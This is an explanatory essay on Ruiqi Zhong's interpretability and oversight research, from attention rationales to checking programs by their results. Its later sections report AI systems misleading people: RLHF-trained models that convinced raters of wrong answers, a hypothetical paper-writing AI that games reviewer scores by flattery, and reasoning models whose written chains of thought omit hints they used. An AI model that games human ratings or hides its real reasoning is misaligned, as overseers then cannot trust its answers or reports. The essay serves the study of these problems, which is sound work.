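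Training attention on rationales has not reliably closed this gap. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues trained one set of BERT's attention weights to match the words that annotators had marked. A score for overlap with those words rose from 0.130 for ordinary BERT to 0.539, but comprehensiveness went from 0.447 to 0.417, meaning that removing the words the model highlighted lowered its confidence no more than it had without the training. In the abstract, they call the explanations "more faithful", and one measure supports this, since the model kept its confidence better than before when only the highlighted words were left in the text.

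Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, compared this method with one that first trains a model to predict hidden rationale labels. On English posts, attention training overlapped far more with the words annotators marked (0.539 against 0.141) but had lower comprehensiveness (0.417 against 0.479). On Portuguese comments, it scored higher on both overlap (0.716 against 0.447) and comprehensiveness (0.454 against 0.158). As with GFBF and MPQA, higher plausibility came with higher faithfulness on one dataset but not the other.

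Some researchers now pursue plausibility for its own sake. In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) tried three ways to make a recurrent model's attention agree with human annotations: penalizing widely spread attention, training on a rule of thumb about which parts of speech matter, and training on the annotations themselves. Training on the annotations improved agreement on all three datasets but lowered accuracy somewhat on inference between sentences. Training the attention weights directly, as Zhong and colleagues had done, did not work for them, so they applied the loss to the scores from which the model computes the weights.

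With every method Nguyen and colleagues used, agreement fell as they stacked more recurrent layers. They suggest that deeper layers blend the words together until they are no longer distinguishable by attention, and they doubt that attention in deep transformers can be made plausible. They did not measure faithfulness, so we can't tell from their results whether the more plausible heat maps were like those on GFBF or those on MPQA.

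## Zhong's later work: explanations that people can check

Zhong's other 2019 paper also used trained attention and credited the method to his paper with Shao and McKeown. Beyond that, any link between the 2019 work and his later research is an interpretation. He later worked on explanations written as sentences, and then on helping people check what language models produce. The abstracts of two talks about this research, *Getting AI to Do Things I Can’t* and *Building Expert-Level Language Models from Decomposed Weak Validations* (2025), mention neither attention nor rationales. But several of the later studies address a problem very similar to the one found on MPQA, where people approved of heat maps that misrepresented the model.

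### Stop words in tweets by gang-involved youth

*Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain* examined a classifier for tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago. Social work researchers hoped that outreach workers could use such a tool to find posts expressing aggression or loss, and step in before grief led to retaliation. But a false alarm might help criminalise a young Black or Latino person who had threatened nobody. Zhong and colleagues ran the masking test on 419 tweets classified as aggression by the best existing model, which Zhong had helped to build. The most influential word was "a" in 15 of them and "on" in 24.

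To confirm the problem, they inserted these words into other tweets and kept the 800 most natural-sounding results for each. Adding "a" changed the model's answer from non-aggression to aggression about 3% of the time, and adding "on" did so about 5% of the time.

Experts who knew the community's language then marked rationales in the aggressive tweets. They were instructed to mark the "minimum set of words" without which they would no longer consider the tweet aggressive. MPQA lacked rationales of this kind. Zhong and his coauthors trained an LSTM's attention on these words with the same kind of penalty as before. The last row of the table combines the results for six inserted words.

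| Measure | Existing model | LSTM, untrained attention | LSTM, trained attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-score | 69.4 | 68.0 | 69.8 |
| Most influential word is in the rationale | 54% | 50% | 69% |
| Insertions that change the answer to aggression | 2.5% | 2.7% | 1.7% |

The GFBF results left open whether training on rationales changes which words a model relies on. The second row helps answer this, because here the training did change them. The F-scores barely show this change, which fits the paper's main message that a model can score well for bad reasons.

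The abstract's claim to "drastically reduce bias" is too strong for the insertion test. The new model made about a third fewer of these mistakes than the existing one, but it made more on two of the six words, "da" and "that". The comparison between the two LSTMs is better evidence for rationales, because the model with trained attention made fewer mistakes on all six words.

### Why attention often settles on salient words

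Untrained attention had focused on the wrong words on GFBF, but in other text classifiers it often focuses on sensible ones. In *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) proposed an explanation based on the order in which a network learns. Early in training, the attention weights are nearly equal, so the classifier receives roughly an average of all the words. It can still learn that certain words tend to occur with certain labels. Giving those words more weight then reduces the loss, so attention shifts to them.

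For a classifier with two labels, the probability of the correct one is

p = σ(a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ)

Here aᵢ is the attention weight at position i, sᵢ is a score for how strongly the vector there supports the correct label, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the weighted total into the probability p. Suppose one word in a four-word sentence has a score of 4 and the others have 0. With equal weights, the total is 1 and p is 0.73. If the informative word gets 70% of the attention, the total rises to 2.8 and p to 0.94. If all four words had the same score, changing the weights would not change p, so training could not improve the weights.

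Snell and colleagues tested this by training networks whose attention they had frozen at equal weights. They ranked the words in each text by how strongly they pointed to the correct label, then checked where the word that got the most attention in a normally trained network fell in that ranking. It was in the top 5% for 53% of whole film reviews and 65% of newsgroup posts, compared with about 5% by chance. The match was much weaker on single sentences from film reviews, at 20% compared with 8% by chance.

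They also made a task that ruled out the first stage. A network had to copy a sequence of words, and every sequence contained the same 40 words in a different order. Each input word therefore occurred equally often with each output word, so counting which words went together was useless. In some of the 20 training runs, the network failed to learn to copy, although it was capable of it. When each sequence used 40 words drawn from a set of 60, the network learned in every run. In another toy example, a model with several sets of attention weights, each starting from different random values, could overcome the difficulty.

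Wiegreffe and Pinter could construct accurate models with misleading attention, but this account helps explain why ordinary training seldom produces them. Training tends to pass first through a stage in which the model learns what individual words mean.

The account assumes that information about a word stays mostly at that word's position, which Snell and colleagues list as one of its main limitations. If the target's vector in the Medicare sentence already held the evidence from "hurt", that assumption would have failed, and the same process would have drawn attention to the target. This is a guess about GFBF, but it fits the errors that Zhong, Shao and McKeown described.

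### From highlighted words to testable sentences

Some reasons cannot be shown by highlighting words, however well a model is trained, and the experts in the tweet study encountered this problem. One post complained about people who loudly demand the release of friends in jail but never send them money. The experts considered it aggressive because it accused those people of dishonesty. No word in the post expresses that accusation, so the experts had nothing suitable to highlight, though they could easily explain the reason in a sentence.

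*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that produces such sentences by comparing two collections of texts and looking for a description that fits one better than the other. If the texts in one collection activate a particular neuron in a network and those in the other don't, a description such as "is military-related" is a proposed explanation of what the neuron detects.

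The language model GPT-3 proposes the descriptions. It could take only a short prompt, so it is given five texts from each collection and completes a sentence about how they differ. Repeating this with different samples gives 60 candidates, many of them wrong or true only of the texts in the prompt. A second model then tests every candidate on 400 random pairs, one text from each collection, by answering whether the description fits the first text better than the second. It answers again with the two texts swapped, so always answering yes gives a score of 0.5, the same as chance. The system returns the five highest-scoring descriptions.

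Zhong and his coauthors counted how often, across 54 classification datasets, at least one of the five descriptions was close to what human annotators had written about the data. They did the rating themselves, without knowing which version of the system had produced each description.

| Version of the system | Datasets described well, out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Smaller GPT-3, no testing of candidates | 4 (7%) |
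| Smaller GPT-3, candidates tested | 17 (31%) |
| Smaller GPT-3 trained for the task, candidates tested | 33 (61%) |
| Larger GPT-3 trained for the task, candidates tested | 41 (76%) |

Testing the candidates quadrupled the success rate without changing the model that proposed them. The researchers did not systematically measure how much testing still helped after they trained that model, but they saw testing rule out some descriptions unrelated to the data.

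The system also found things that people had overlooked. Several research groups had used one dataset to study whether sentences were subjective, but the system described it as a contrast between film reviews and plot summaries, the two sources its creators had built it from. In a collection of spam text messages, the system picked out hyperlinks, and models trained on that collection classified every message with a hyperlink as spam.

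A single heat map doesn't show how a model will treat the next sentence. People can check a description like "contains a hyperlink" against any set of texts and count how often it holds. But it describes the data, and a model trained on that data may not use the pattern. Finding out requires a further test, such as inserting "on" into a tweet.

### Can people predict a model from its explanation?

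Language models can also explain their own answers. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether these explanations let people predict the model's answers to related questions. The first author, Yanda Chen, and co-author McKeown had both worked on the tweet study.

In one example, GPT-4 answered that it might be hard to find a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people seldom eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same of pork belly, but it answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. The explanation was coherent and factually correct but misleading about how the model would behave.

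For each explanation about a yes-or-no question, a language model wrote ten related questions. Three human annotators judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one. They used general knowledge to fill gaps but followed the explanation even if they disagreed with it, and they set aside questions for which it implied no answer. *Precision* is the share of the remaining questions on which the model that gave the explanation answered as the annotators expected. Chen and colleagues also measured *generality*, which is higher when an explanation has implications for a wider variety of questions. For instance, "Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork".

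Precision was about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when the model had two possible answers. Explanations written before the answer were not substantially better than those written after it. As with the MPQA heat maps, people's approval of an explanation was a poor guide to the model's behaviour. Precision did not correlate with plausibility, which here meant how factually correct and logically coherent people found the explanation.

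It is hard to say how bad 80% is. Guessing would give 50%, but a person who knows the subject might predict a fairly accurate model's answers quite well without an explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) points out that Chen and colleagues only asked for predictions with explanations available. It uses a two-phase design to measure whether people predict better after reading the explanations.

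Another check by Chen and colleagues partly addresses this worry. They made a model justify the answer it had rejected, on questions it normally got right. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the content of an explanation strongly affected what people predicted. However, the annotators often disagreed, especially in a second task where the model chose the better of two replies to a post, so the exact figures depend partly on subjective judgments.

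### When people reward what convinces them

Chen and colleagues warned that training models to win human approval might not make their explanations more precise. Companies commonly train models this way using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested how RLHF affects human judgment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long passages were correct, and compared models before and after RLHF.

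After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems. Nobody had instructed the models to mislead. People given more time to check might have caught more of the errors, but raters in real training also have limited time.

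Zhong's lecture slides, *Scalable Oversight for Advanced AI System*, describe this problem in general terms. Developers cannot easily measure what they want from a model, so they train it on a substitute, such as human ratings, and the model may learn to exploit the difference between the two. His example is an AI that writes research papers and learns from reviewers' scores. It might add impressive plots and pointless proofs, or cite the reviewers' own work and praise it. Reviewing the code and trying to reproduce the result would be a better evaluation, but it takes far more effort.

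"Scalable oversight" is the search for ways to help people judge such work as the tasks get harder. In the three approaches the slides describe, a model criticises its own answer, two models debate in front of a human judge, or people split a task into parts small enough to evaluate. To test a method, researchers can choose a task on which the model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The method succeeds if non-experts using the model do better than either the model or non-experts alone, judged against expert answers.

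### Checking a program by its results

Zhong's main example of this approach is a study with Charlie Snell, Dan Klein and Jason Eisner, *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (2023). The task was to match a question in English with the right query in SQL, a language for retrieving information from databases. The language model Codex proposed several queries. Participants who didn't know SQL could not read them, so the system ran the queries on a tiny database and asked the participants to answer the English question from the same data. Their answer ruled out every query that gave a different result.

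Suppose someone asks how old the youngest person in department A is. The first database below comes from the lecture, and the second adds an invented third person.

| Candidate query | Collin, 26 (A); Bob, 23 (A) | The same, plus Dana, 20 (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Youngest age in the whole table | 23 | 20 |
| Youngest age in department A | 23 | 23 |
| Oldest age in department A | 26 | 26 |

With the first database, the correct answer of 23 fits two of the three queries. With Dana included, the correct answer fits only the right query. If the three queries are equally likely at the start, an answer gives 0.92 bits of information on average with the first database and 1.58 bits with the second. The system searches for informative databases that are small enough to read. It generates large random ones and then removes rows, and it can present several databases in turn.

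Codex's first choice was correct 59% of the time. With the non-programmers' answers, accuracy rose to 75%, the same as for the experts who originally labelled the dataset. Zhong and his colleagues used their own system to help determine the correct queries, which might have biased the results in its favour, although they also read the SQL and discussed disagreements with the original annotators. According to the abstract on Zhong's ACL Anthology page, the method also exposed many subtle errors in the expert labels.

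The non-programmers could check a query without an explanation of it by comparing its result with an answer they had worked out themselves. This works only if people can solve a small but useful example of the problem. For harder questions, they would need some other kind of help.

In the abstract of his 2025 talk, Zhong connects this study with the search for patterns in text. Both replace a difficult check with easier ones. People or models can check a program's results instead of its code, and they can check a claimed pattern on individual texts instead of a whole dataset. The 2019 masking test has something in common with this (the comparison is not Zhong's), because it tests an explanation against what the model does when one word changes.

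### Do models' written reasons show how they reached an answer?

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Like the heat maps people once read as explanations, this reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer. Yanda Chen, by then at Anthropic, and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to questions and looked at cases where a model had evidently used the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Those models are now old, but the question remains open. In *Oversight Foundation Models* (2026), Steinhardt, who co-advised Zhong's PhD, proposes training AI assistants to investigate other models, and would like to ask one whether a model's chain of thought is "load-bearing" or a rationalisation of an answer it already had.
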